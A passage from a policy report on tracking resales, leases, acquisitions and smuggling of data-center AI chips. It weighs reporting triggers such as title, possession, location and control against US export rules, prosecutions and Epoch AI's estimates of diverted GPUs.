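Bankruptcy sales leave the best public record. US bankruptcy rules generally require an itemised statement of sales outside the ordinary course of business, including what was sold, the buyer and the price. This is close to a transfer report, but it need not include serial numbers. A failed AI company's chips may also never be sold separately. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to the AI company xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out where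 it stands.

Universities must also record a serial number or other identifier for equipment bought with federal grants, and the date and price of any later sale. The rule does not require them to record the buyer's name, which is the information a chip register would need most.

Repair shops can make a register inaccurate without selling anything. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters from the computer-hardware outlet Gamers Nexus visited Chinese shops that salvage parts from dead cards and rebuild some with more memory than Nvidia gave them. If a shop moves a GPU to a new circuit board, a serial number printed on the old board stays behind. An owner might honestly report a card as scrapped, and its GPU, still working, could then reappear under another number or none. Dead cards are common enough for this to matter. McNulty estimates that about 9 percent of data-center GPUs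 fail each year, or 900 for a company with 10,000, although manufacturers presumably take many of those back under warranty.

### One server and its serial numbers

Suppose a cloud company in Virginia retires an eight-GPU H100 server that it bought in 2023, and a start-up in Ohio later acquires it. The server has a serial number on its case, and each GPU module and storage drive has its own. No published study seems to measure how often resellers record these numbers, so the steps below describe ordinary practice.

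1. The server maker already has the server's number and the cloud company's name. It probably has the eight module numbers too, because it needs them to handle warranty claims.
2. The cloud company asks its lender for permission if it bought the server with borrowed money. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, report that the credit agreements of three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, don't let them sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The lender may have a list of the servers that secure its loan.
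3. Staff take the server out of its rack and mark it as retired in the company's asset register, usually under the server's number. Their monitoring software could also have read the number of each GPU while the server was running.
4. A disposal firm collects the server, scans its label and erases the drives. The erasure certificate lists the drives because they held customers' data. It has no need to mention the GPUs.
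5. A technician tests the GPUs with software that can read their serial numbers. If one has failed, he may replace it with a module from another server. The server maker's list of modules is now wrong for both machines.
6. The disposal firm sends the start-up an invoice. It may give the server's number, or just "one H100 server, used".
7. The start-up installs the server and adds it to its own register. It may also ask Nvidia whether any warranty remains, using an online form for individual products. Nvidia could then learn that someone was asking about the chip, but not necessarily that it had a new owner.

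By the end, four companies probably have a record of at least the server's number, but no authority has any of those records. An investigator could still trace this server further than ATF can usually trace a gun, because the cloud company and the disposal firm both keep business records. The investigator would need the legal power to demand those records, and the firms would have to still exist.

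Records that list only the number on the case become useless if the start-up sells the modules separately. A seller whose test software has already read the GPUs' numbers could list each GPU in a transfer report with little extra work.

If a broker had arranged the sale instead, steps 4 and 5 might not have happened. The broker could forward photographs of the server to the start-up and take a commission without recording any serial number. The server would go straight from one data centre to the other.

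### What used GPUs cost

Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) and Stoa publish prices for used chips, and IntuitionLabs collected more from forums and Compute Exchange. All the prices are per GPU, and most are asking prices or estimates. Stoa labels some of its figures as illustrative.

| GPU | Individual sellers | Barkr, April 2026 | Compute Exchange, third quarter 2026 | Stoa, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
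| A100 | $2,000–4,500 (40 GB) | $10,000–15,000 | $7,000–9,500 (80 GB) | $9,490 (80 GB) |
| H100 | $18,000 (three unused modules) | $25,000–30,000 | $16,000–20,000 for a card, $22,000–27,000 for a module | $25,860 for a module |
| H200 | No figure | No figure | No figure | $33,850 |
| B200 | No figure | No figure | No figure | $43,860 |

Some of the spread in prices reflects differences in the hardware. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory is worth more than one with 40, and a commenter quoted by IntuitionLabs said that A100 modules sold for as little as $2,500 because most people "can't do anything with them" without the right server. But some of the spread comes from disagreement between sources. In the same month that Barkr valued an A100 at $10,000 or more, *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the reseller Standard Mobile Company, put it at $2,800 to $4,500 without naming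 a source.

The publishers also have commercial interests in GPU pricing. Barkr sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as collateral. Compute Exchange has the same chief executive as Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price indexes. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lenders have no good reference for a GPU's future value.

Sources agree more on the trend. According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, the price of a used H100 peaked at about $50,000 in mid-2024 and then fell sharply. But Barkr's index, which adjusts for the mix of models on sale, was 18 percent higher in March 2026 than in July 2024. In September, an automatically written item on the Chinese finance site Jinrongjie (金融界) cited a Silicon Data estimate that a used B200 was selling for 158 percent of its launch price.

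These prices contradict a forecast in *AI Chip Lifespans*, by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argued that each new generation of chips would make older ones too inefficient to run, and that resale prices would not support the five or six years of useful life that companies assume in their accounts. He may still be right about the longer term, but shortages of computing power kept prices up through September 2026.

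High prices should make reporting easier to enforce. At $25,000 per GPU, an eight-GPU server is worth $200,000. Even a laboratory that sells only one server will normally want a contract, a bank transfer and insured delivery. These leave an auditor the kind of evidence that the $500 pistol sale in a McDonald's car park did not.

### How many are sold

Nobody knows how many used data-center GPUs are resold each year. Standard Mobile Company valued the GPUs displaced by upgrades in 2025–2026 at $4.2 billion but did not explain how it calculated this. That value would equal 168,000 chips if all were H100s at $25,000 each, or 1.5 million if all were A100s at the company's own lowest price. The estimate also includes every chip that owners replaced, whether or not they sold it. IntuitionLabs cites a better-sourced estimate of $28.3 billion for IT asset disposal in 2025, but that covers every kind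 of computer equipment.

Company accounts don't supply the missing resale data. Amazon disclosed that it had retired some servers and networking equipment early, but IntuitionLabs points out that the filing does not show whether the equipment included GPUs or whether anyone bought it.

Most installed chips probably stay where they are. Lenders restrict sales, and Cape Fear Advisors observe that companies rarely dismantle or move a rack once it has power, cooling and network connections. Barkr considers a server in a working data centre with a secure power supply much more valuable than the same server in a warehouse. Old chips can also keep earning rental income. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029.

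Some GPUs sold on the used market have never been used. Barkr reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, first reached resellers in quantity in early 2026, mainly from cancelled orders and reassigned short leases. A notification rule would have to specify whether selling a place in the order queue counts as a transfer. If the manufacturer ships directly to the new buyer, its delivery record should be enough, but the authority needs a second report if the first buyer takes delivery and resells the crates unopened.

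### Thousands of B300s in November 2026

The largest resale offers on record came from companies whose plans a government had just disrupted. On 19 November a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Six days later CNBC reported that sellers were offering an unusually large number of GPUs, including thousands of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) summarises CNBC's three sources. Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said that the surge came directly from the rule and that one seller had given it as the reason. The other two sources said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

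Duhamel and another source told CNBC that sellers had proposed deals for thousands of B300s. CNBC's sources did not establish that any of these deals closed. Several brokers can offer the same lot, so adding up the offers may count some chips more than once.

Rental prices suggest that the problem was companies holding chips that others needed, more than an overall surplus, although The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes the episode as a sudden excess of supply. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hourly price of a B300 fell 7 percent in less than a month, to $7.19, but was still more than 50 percent higher than a year earlier. New orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so a company that needed B300s sooner had a strong reason to buy them from an existing owner.

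The likely sellers in this episode appear to be companies with large orders, lawyers and a regulator's attention, unlike occasional gun sellers. A reporting rule could reach them by covering owners above a certain size. The profit test for gun dealers would miss them because they ordered the chips to use rather than to resell.

Existing export rules might miss some of these sales as well. If an American company bought the servers in Malaysia and shipped them to the United States, that would not be an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. US customs would have an import declaration, but the last export record would still place the chips in Malaysia.

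Prices in China give some sellers a strong motive to avoid any register. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a server there, five to six times the US price. On those figures, a seller could gain more than $2.5 million by sending one server to Shenzhen instead of to an American buyer. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that the price of older A100 servers there tripled to as much as $82,000. If such a server has eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, close to what Stoa lists for a single A100. The price gap for old chips in June would then be much smaller than the gap for new ones in November.

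### 132 Chinese listings

The best evidence on lot sizes in China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist, who called for transfer notifications in the report, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that US rules barred from sale to China. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. The implied total was around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024.

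Grunewald and Fist call this data "patchy and likely unreliable". The listings are better evidence that sellers want to be seen as wholesalers than of how many chips they hold. Two sellers may be advertising the same servers. A broker may list what he thinks he can obtain, and a scammer may list chips that don't exist, as some of the gun sellers who dealt with GAO's agents seem to have done with guns. Sellers with large stocks have more reason to mention quantities, and a few huge claims can raise the average far above the typical lot.

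Even so, 1,200 GPUs would fill 150 eight-GPU servers. If the true average were a tenth of that, a typical server listing would still offer fifteen servers. The card listings are more surprising, because cards are the easiest form for an individual to sell, yet these sellers claimed to have hundreds. No comparable data exist for the United States or Europe, where most sellers of used chips are doing nothing illegal and may behave differently.

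### How close this is to private gun sales

Private gun sellers are numerous and mostly individuals, and the guns they sell usually work as well in the buyer's home as in the seller's. They posted about 1.6 million ads a year on Armslist alone. The number of companies and people who own data-center GPUs is unknown, but the businesses that trade in them at scale are few enough to list. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for AI computing, told Bloomberg that it tracks more than 200 data-center companies.

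Power and cooling requirements keep most individuals out of the server market. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about ten kilowatts, several times what a household socket supplies, and it needs fast networking and someone who knows how to run it. Kshirsagar argues that the potential buyers and sellers of used chips are therefore largely the same companies. Most other businesses that want computing power rent it. If he is right, an authority that kept in touch with a few hundred data centre operators would already know both parties to many sales.

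Buyers also prefer whole servers, which are larger and more conspicuous than single cards. In Barkr's early transaction data, eight-GPU servers sold about four times faster than single cards, because companies buy by the server and a card needs a compatible machine. Speed of sale doesn't measure how many of each are sold. Barkr's customers are also lenders, who mostly deal with fleets, so its data would include few sales of single cards between hobbyists.

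Sales of those single cards most resemble private gun sales. The seller may be an individual, and the parties may meet through a forum that keeps no record of the sale. Gamers Nexus describes a smuggler who drove around the western United States with a GPU testing rig in his Prius. Some cards in this trade are probably gaming models, which most proposed chip rules would not cover. Nobody has measured what share of used data-center GPUs individuals sell, or how many sales involve fewer than eight GPUs.

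Someone who buys a used card from a stranger can't count on getting warranty coverage in return for registering it. A reseller's warranty may have ended when the card was sold, and Nvidia publishes no standard warranty term for its data-center GPUs.

Individual sellers may become more important as the chips age. The V100, which Nvidia released before the A100, now sells for roughly $600 to $1,200, and IntuitionLabs found hobbyists trading it on forums a few at a time. If A100s and H100s come to be traded the same way, there will be many more one-off sellers, but by then each chip will be a much smaller share of the computing power that governments want to track.

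## What contracts and filings show about accelerators that move inside servers, leases and acquisitions

AI chips also change hands in deals that aren't chip sales. A company may lease out its servers, lose them to a lender, or be bought by a competitor, servers included. Such companies usually have lawyers, so they are less likely than a one-off seller to overlook a reporting duty. Whether they have that duty depends on which events the rule covers.

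### Which serial number to report

In December 2026 SpaceX, which makes rockets and now also sells AI computing, signed a lease for "GPU pods", according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), a newsletter summary of the company's filings. SpaceX also measures its installed GPUs by the electricity they need, which came to 1.7 gigawatts in September, up from 0.6 a year earlier. An authority could not tell from a number of pods or gigawatts which chips the company holds.

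The US export controls that took effect in November 2026 list both the chips and the computers that contain them. The controls still apply after someone builds a US-origin chip into a foreign-made machine, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A server maker in Taiwan therefore can't take the chips outside the rules by building them into servers.

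A report could identify hardware by the serial number of the server, the baseboard or each module. The server's number requires only one entry per machine, but it identifies none of the eight modules inside. The baseboard's number doesn't reliably identify them either, because a technician can replace a module and leave the board in place. Module numbers are the most accurate but require far more entries. The best compromise is probably one report per server with a list of its modules attached, since software can read the module numbers. Printed labels are less reliable. US prosecutors allege that one smuggling network put an invented brand on controlled chips in American warehouses, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

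Repairs would soon make such a list out of date. McNulty's 9 percent annual failure rate comes from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days, Meta counted 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At that pace, the cluster would have about 1,490 such interruptions a year, or 9 for every 100 GPUs. The replacement rate is probably lower, because a restart clears some faults. But even at 5 percent, a company with 1,000 eight-GPU servers would replace 400 modules a year, more than one a day.

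If a technician moves a working module between two of the company's own servers, the holder stays the same and a report would serve little purpose. If the company returns a dead module to the manufacturer and gets a new one, two chips have changed hands. In a similar case for guns, ATF's regulations waive Form 4473 when a dealer returns a repaired gun, or a replacement, to the person who brought in the original.

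A chip rule could also waive individual reports for warranty swaps and instead have the manufacturer submit a quarterly list of old and new serial numbers. The manufacturer should also confirm that it received each failed module. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as failed and sell them.

### A $51.3 billion lease

In a simple sale, the buyer usually owns, houses, runs and uses the server. Under a lease, one company can own the server, a second can rent it, a third can run the data centre that houses it, and a fourth can use it remotely.

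SpaceX's lease is the largest recent example. Miller (2026), in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*, reported the October commitment, which SpaceX called the largest of its kind. In the signed version, which is larger, a company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of equipment in batches and lease it to SpaceX. If each GPU and its share of the rack cost $50,000, that would buy about a million GPUs.

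SpaceX pays 15 percent of a batch's price before the lessor buys it, and the rest, with interest, over 19 quarters. It can then buy the batch for a nominal sum. SpaceX also chooses the data centres, which its filing doesn't name.

When the first batch arrives, probably in the first half of 2027, a rule based on ownership would require a report naming the Apollo-managed company, whose staff may never go near the machines. A rule based on possession would require a report naming SpaceX instead. When SpaceX buys the batch about five years later, only the ownership rule would require a second report, even though SpaceX would still be running the same machines in the same place. In the meantime, SpaceX could rent the computing power to one customer after another without a report under either rule.

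It isn't even certain who owns the chips. The Uniform Commercial Code, a body of commercial law that US states have adopted with local variations, treats a lease as a secured loan if the lessee cannot cancel it and can buy the goods at the end for a nominal price. SpaceX can end its lease early only by paying the outstanding balance and a further charge. A court might well decide that SpaceX owned the equipment from the start and that the lessor was a lender. Two honest companies could therefore disagree about who owns the chips. State vehicle records often avoid this problem by listing the leasing company as owner and the driver as the registered user, and a chip register could also list the owner and holder separately.

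Lenders have their own reason to track the hardware, because they want to be able to find their collateral. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, reports a worry among SpaceX's creditors that the chips could end up in orbit, where nobody could reclaim them after a default. The lease may not guarantee in writing that the chips will stay on Earth. Few lenders face that particular risk, but any lender's equipment list could serve as the second record that private gun sales lack.

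Leases can also make possession unclear. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lambda, a cloud company, raised about $1 billion of private debt for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease. Microsoft plainly has the chips if it installs them in its own building, but if Lambda keeps them in a data centre it runs, the lease may just reserve computing power. A possession rule would need a test for such cases, perhaps who has the right to remove the machines from the building.

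If a company sells its servers and leases them back, only legal ownership changes, so the sale would have to be reported under an ownership rule but not under a possession rule. Lambda's relationship with Nvidia comes close to this. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor*, reports that Lambda was borrowing to fund a contract with Nvidia, which is its supplier, investor and largest customer. Nvidia may therefore be paying to use chips that it sold. This would be a true leaseback only if Nvidia was already using the chips when it sold them, but either way an ownership record would name Lambda and omit the biggest user.

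### Special-purpose companies and repossession

Lenders often want GPUs held by a special-purpose company, which exists only to own particular assets and owe the debts secured on them. CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU cloud companies, has borrowed through such subsidiaries. If it transfers servers to one, the subsidiary becomes their legal owner, but CoreWeave's staff keep running them.

Lenders depend on the hardware to different degrees. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists an $8.5 billion CoreWeave loan backed by a contract with Meta. With some exceptions, its lenders have no claim on CoreWeave's other assets if the borrower defaults. CoreWeave itself guarantees a newer $2.6 billion loan, which finances 70 percent of the GPUs' cost.

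A lawful special-purpose company can also look suspicious. A new company that suddenly makes large cross-border payments is a warning sign of chip smuggling, according to Morrison Foerster's advice to banks, and so is a payer that doesn't match the listed user of the chips. A foreign special-purpose company that leases out chips could easily fit both descriptions. A transfer report that named only the leasing company would be accurate but nearly useless, so it should also name the firm that manages the leasing company and the company that will have the chips.

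After a default, xAI's lenders, for example, could rent out its cluster near Memphis without moving a machine or first taking title. McNulty doubts that lenders would want to, because the cluster's value depends on staff who know how to keep it working. They would probably hire an operator, which would then possess the chips. A possession rule would require a report at that point, but an ownership rule might not require one until the lenders sold the hardware.

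Lenders to a special-purpose company commonly also have a claim on its shares. If they take the shares, control of the company changes, but the company still owns the GPUs and the same operator may still run them. A rule triggered only by a change in title or possession would miss this takeover, even if it involved as many chips as the Memphis cluster.

US lenders normally file a public notice of their claim with a state office. The notice names the borrower and describes the collateral, but "all assets" is a sufficient description. An investigator could use these notices to find companies that have borrowed against equipment, but would still need the lenders' own collateral lists to find the chips.

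### A rule about use

A company in Shanghai can train a model on GPUs in Malaysia by renting time on them, without owning the chips or going near them. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and 2014 that export rules did not cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that position in a rule it announced on 16 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is.

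The rule sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers.

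A change of use after delivery can also require a licence. Suppose a Malaysian data centre with 200 H100 servers has only local customers, then rents 100 of the servers to a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The deal exceeds the threshold and needs a licence, even though nobody has sold or moved anything. The data centre's owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer" must obtain it, even if that party had no role in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

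The rule regulates use, so it covers the deals that ownership and possession rules miss. But it doesn't create a register of users, because data centres need not report smaller customers or customers from elsewhere. The threshold also applies separately to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that share work as a single system, so a Chinese company could apparently stay below it by renting 90 servers from each of several unconnected data centres.

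The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the customer, but data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

The same rule also has a provision for reporting transfers. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter or seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian firm that sold its only AI server to the local branch of an American company would therefore seem to have a duty to report the sale, even if it had never sold one before. If it sold the server to another Malaysian firm, it would generally need a licence.

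This is the closest current US law comes to a notification rule for one-off resales. As with state gun laws, many of the people it covers probably won't know about it, since a small firm in Penang has little reason to keep up with American regulations. The Bureau does punish some transfers within a single country. In January 2026 it settled for $1.5 million with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had passed chipmaking equipment or related items to a restricted factory, according to Morrison Foerster.

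The legal basis for regulating remote access could be firmer. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly give export officials the power to regulate it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the claims in the new rule about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". If a court narrowed the rule, officials could still set conditions on remote use in individual export licences, as they did in January for some older chips sold to China.

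### Buying the company instead of the chips

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI in exchange for SpaceX shares, and xAI became a subsidiary. A company acquired this way keeps its assets, so title to its GPUs does not have to change. Its parent changes, but its ultimate controller may not. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so xAI's GPUs remained under his control after the deal.

More such deals may follow. SpaceX's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), mentions evaluating a possible combination with Tesla. In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) expects many GPU cloud companies to run out of credit and stronger firms to buy their assets at a discount. He quotes Musk, who is not a neutral observer, predicting the same for more than 200 of them.

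A buyer may prefer an asset purchase, in which it takes the data centre and servers but leaves the old company behind, often with its debts. Title to every server then passes to the buyer, and the contract normally lists what is included. An ownership rule would require a report for each server. If the buyer bought the company's shares instead, it would control the same servers, but no report would be due.

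The difference would be easy to exploit. Someone who wanted to sell a single $200,000 server without reporting the buyer could transfer it to a new company, which might cost a few hundred dollars to set up, and then sell the shares. Unless the company had bought the server in the first place, that transfer would change the title and require a report, but the report would name only the new company, so the eventual buyer would never appear in the register.

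US arms-export law closes this gap by requiring companies to report changes in ownership. Under section 122.4 of the ITAR, a registered arms maker, exporter or broker must tell the State Department within five days of a change in its ownership or control, and at least 60 days before a planned sale of the company to a foreign buyer. After a merger or acquisition, the new entity must also identify the registrations and licences it will keep using. The notice doesn't list individual weapons, so it works best alongside records of who holds which weapons. AI chip owners have no comparable registration, and a similar notice would be of little use without one.

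Gun law covers the purchase of a gun shop through either its shares or its assets. If someone buys the shares of an incorporated shop, the shop keeps its licence and must notify ATF of the change in control within 30 days. If someone buys the business and its inventory, the licence doesn't pass to the buyer, who must obtain one before opening. The former owner's sales records go to the successor, so ATF can still trace old sales through the shop. An executor or bankruptcy trustee must send the existing licence to ATF for endorsement and may then run the business under it until it expires.

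The handover of records is the part most worth copying. A failing cloud company may have the only complete list of which modules are in which servers, and its staff may leave before the sale closes. A chip rule could require the buyer to obtain that list and file a corrected copy within a few months. The rule should also cover share purchases, because a new parent company may otherwise have no reason to check what its subsidiary has.

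### Title, possession, location and control

A reporting rule could use a change in title, possession, location or control as its trigger. Title changes when the machines get a new legal owner, and possession changes when a different company has them. Location changes when the machines move to another site. Control changes when someone new gains control of a company that owns or has the chips.

Changes in possession and control are the best pair of reporting triggers for tracking who has large amounts of computing power. They would not require reports of leasebacks or purchases at the end of a lease, where the same company keeps running the same machines. To detect chips leaving a country, an authority would also need reports of changes in location. A change in title is the least informative trigger, although a legal owner can help confirm what the holder reports. None of these four triggers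 covers a new remote customer, so use needs its own rule.

| Event | Title | Possession | Location | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells a server and ships it to the buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A manufacturer replaces a dead module | Only if the rule counts modules | Only if the rule counts modules | Only if the rule counts modules | No |
| An owner moves servers between its own data centres | No | No | Yes | No |
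| A manufacturer delivers new servers under a lease | Yes, to the lessor | Yes, to the lessee | Yes | No |
| The lessee buys the servers when the lease ends | Yes, unless the law already treated it as owner | No | No | No |
| A company sells its servers and leases them back | Usually | No | No | No |
| A company puts its GPUs in a special-purpose subsidiary | Yes | No, if the parent still runs them | No | No |
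| Lenders take over a cluster and rent it out in place | Not until they take title or sell it | Yes | No | No |
| Lenders take the shares of a special-purpose company | No | Only if they change the operator | No | Yes |
| A data centre gets a new remote customer | No | No | No | No |
| A buyer acquires a company's shares | No | No | No | Yes |
| A buyer acquires a data centre and its servers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

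## What smuggling cases and estimates show about who sold the diverted chips

Past shipments of chips to China without a licence show which transfers do the most damage in practice. In the main US prosecutions, the chips were diverted through companies that looked like ordinary customers or resellers, with paperwork that gave a false user or destination. None of the defendants in these cases is an occasional seller. Published estimates of the total also point to a few very large buyers, but they reveal much less about small sales, which are harder to find.

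### Four prosecutions

The largest case concerns servers from Supermicro, a California company that builds them around Nvidia's chips. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 against Wally Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers that were really for customers in China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The records Supermicro relied on to approve the orders named the Southeast Asian company as the end user.

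Supermicro is not a defendant, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges. His trial was postponed from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

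Hao Global was a small Texas company that bought its chips from a supplier in North Carolina. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that a prosecutor called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Court documents seen by the news site CyberScoop list more than 7,000 GPUs. The shipping papers misstated both the goods and their recipients.

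The owners of Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never sold any real estate, used it to buy GPUs for export to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). An Alabama electronics company supplied some of the GPUs. SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025) reported that this supplier, Bitworks, was a legal reseller of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that 400 A100s reached China in two shipments, and that the defendants lied about the destination and used fake contracts. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

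Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, offers mainly Supermicro-based servers on its public website. Agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. The export documents allegedly named end users who were allowed to have the servers.

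| Case | Type of seller | Lot size | Record that was false | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Insiders at a manufacturer, with a broker and a pass-through buyer | $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted within weeks | End-user records | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaits trial; Chang was last reported a fugitive |
| Hao Global | Shell company that bought from a US supplier | More than 7,000 GPUs exported or attempted | Shipping papers | Company and owner pleaded guilty; the court had set sentencing for February 2026 |
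| Janford Realtor | Front company, supplied by a legal reseller | 400 A100s exported; two more lots stopped | Contracts and export papers | Four people indicted in November 2025; apparently still awaiting trial |
| Earthmade Computer | Established reseller | More than $300 million in total; one order of 27 servers | Export documents naming the end users | Owner arrested in October 2026 |

Only Hsu, his company and Sun have admitted guilt, and the other defendants are presumed innocent. The $2.5 billion covers everything the Southeast Asian company bought and is not a court finding of how much it sent to China.

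### Twelve allegations, two of them huge

*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists twelve cases of alleged diversion, with a number of chips for each. The allegations come from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed. The last column below gives each case's share of Epoch AI's total.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
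|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.5% |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | 2.0% |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 | 1.7% |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.9% |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | 0.6% |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.6% |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | Under 0.1% |
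| A Shenzhen merchant | 60 | 19 | Under 0.01% |
| A college student | 6 | 2 | Under 0.01% |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The two largest cases involve more H100-equivalents than chips because many of the chips are B200s, each of which counts as more than two H100s. The older A100 counts as about a third of an H100.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 90 percent. The five cases of fewer than 2,000 chips come to about 3,500, or just over 1 percent. Leslie Zhou's case is on the 2,000-chip boundary, and including it would raise the small cases' share to 2 percent. The merchant and the student, the only two who look at all like individual sellers, account for less than 0.01 percent.

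These shares depend heavily on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that nobody has proved to be a smuggler. The smuggling allegation rests on two figures that Epoch AI takes from Bloomberg's reporting. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment across the company's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or with a lawful buyer whom no register recorded. With a reliable register of transfers, Nvidia could at least have identified any that were sold lawfully.

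The small cases remain a small share of the total under a stricter count that excludes Megaspeed and, for Supermicro, includes only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, they would amount to about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining eleven cases would then total roughly 57,000 H100-equivalents, with Supermicro accounting for about half and the cases of fewer than 2,000 chips for about 6 percent.

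Hao Global is a small case only because Epoch AI counts just the 1,776 chips that the plea deal treats as having reached China. It would be a medium-sized case if the count included all 7,000 chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export.

### How 282,000 becomes 660,000

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of the AI computing power in China and about 3 percent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres abroad.

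The figure combines an estimate of the chips diverted from lawful trade with an estimate of the chips on sale in China. The two should in principle agree, because Epoch AI assumes that every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold. When a Chinese company obtains chips for itself through its own front firm, Epoch AI counts the handover from the front firm to the company as a resale.

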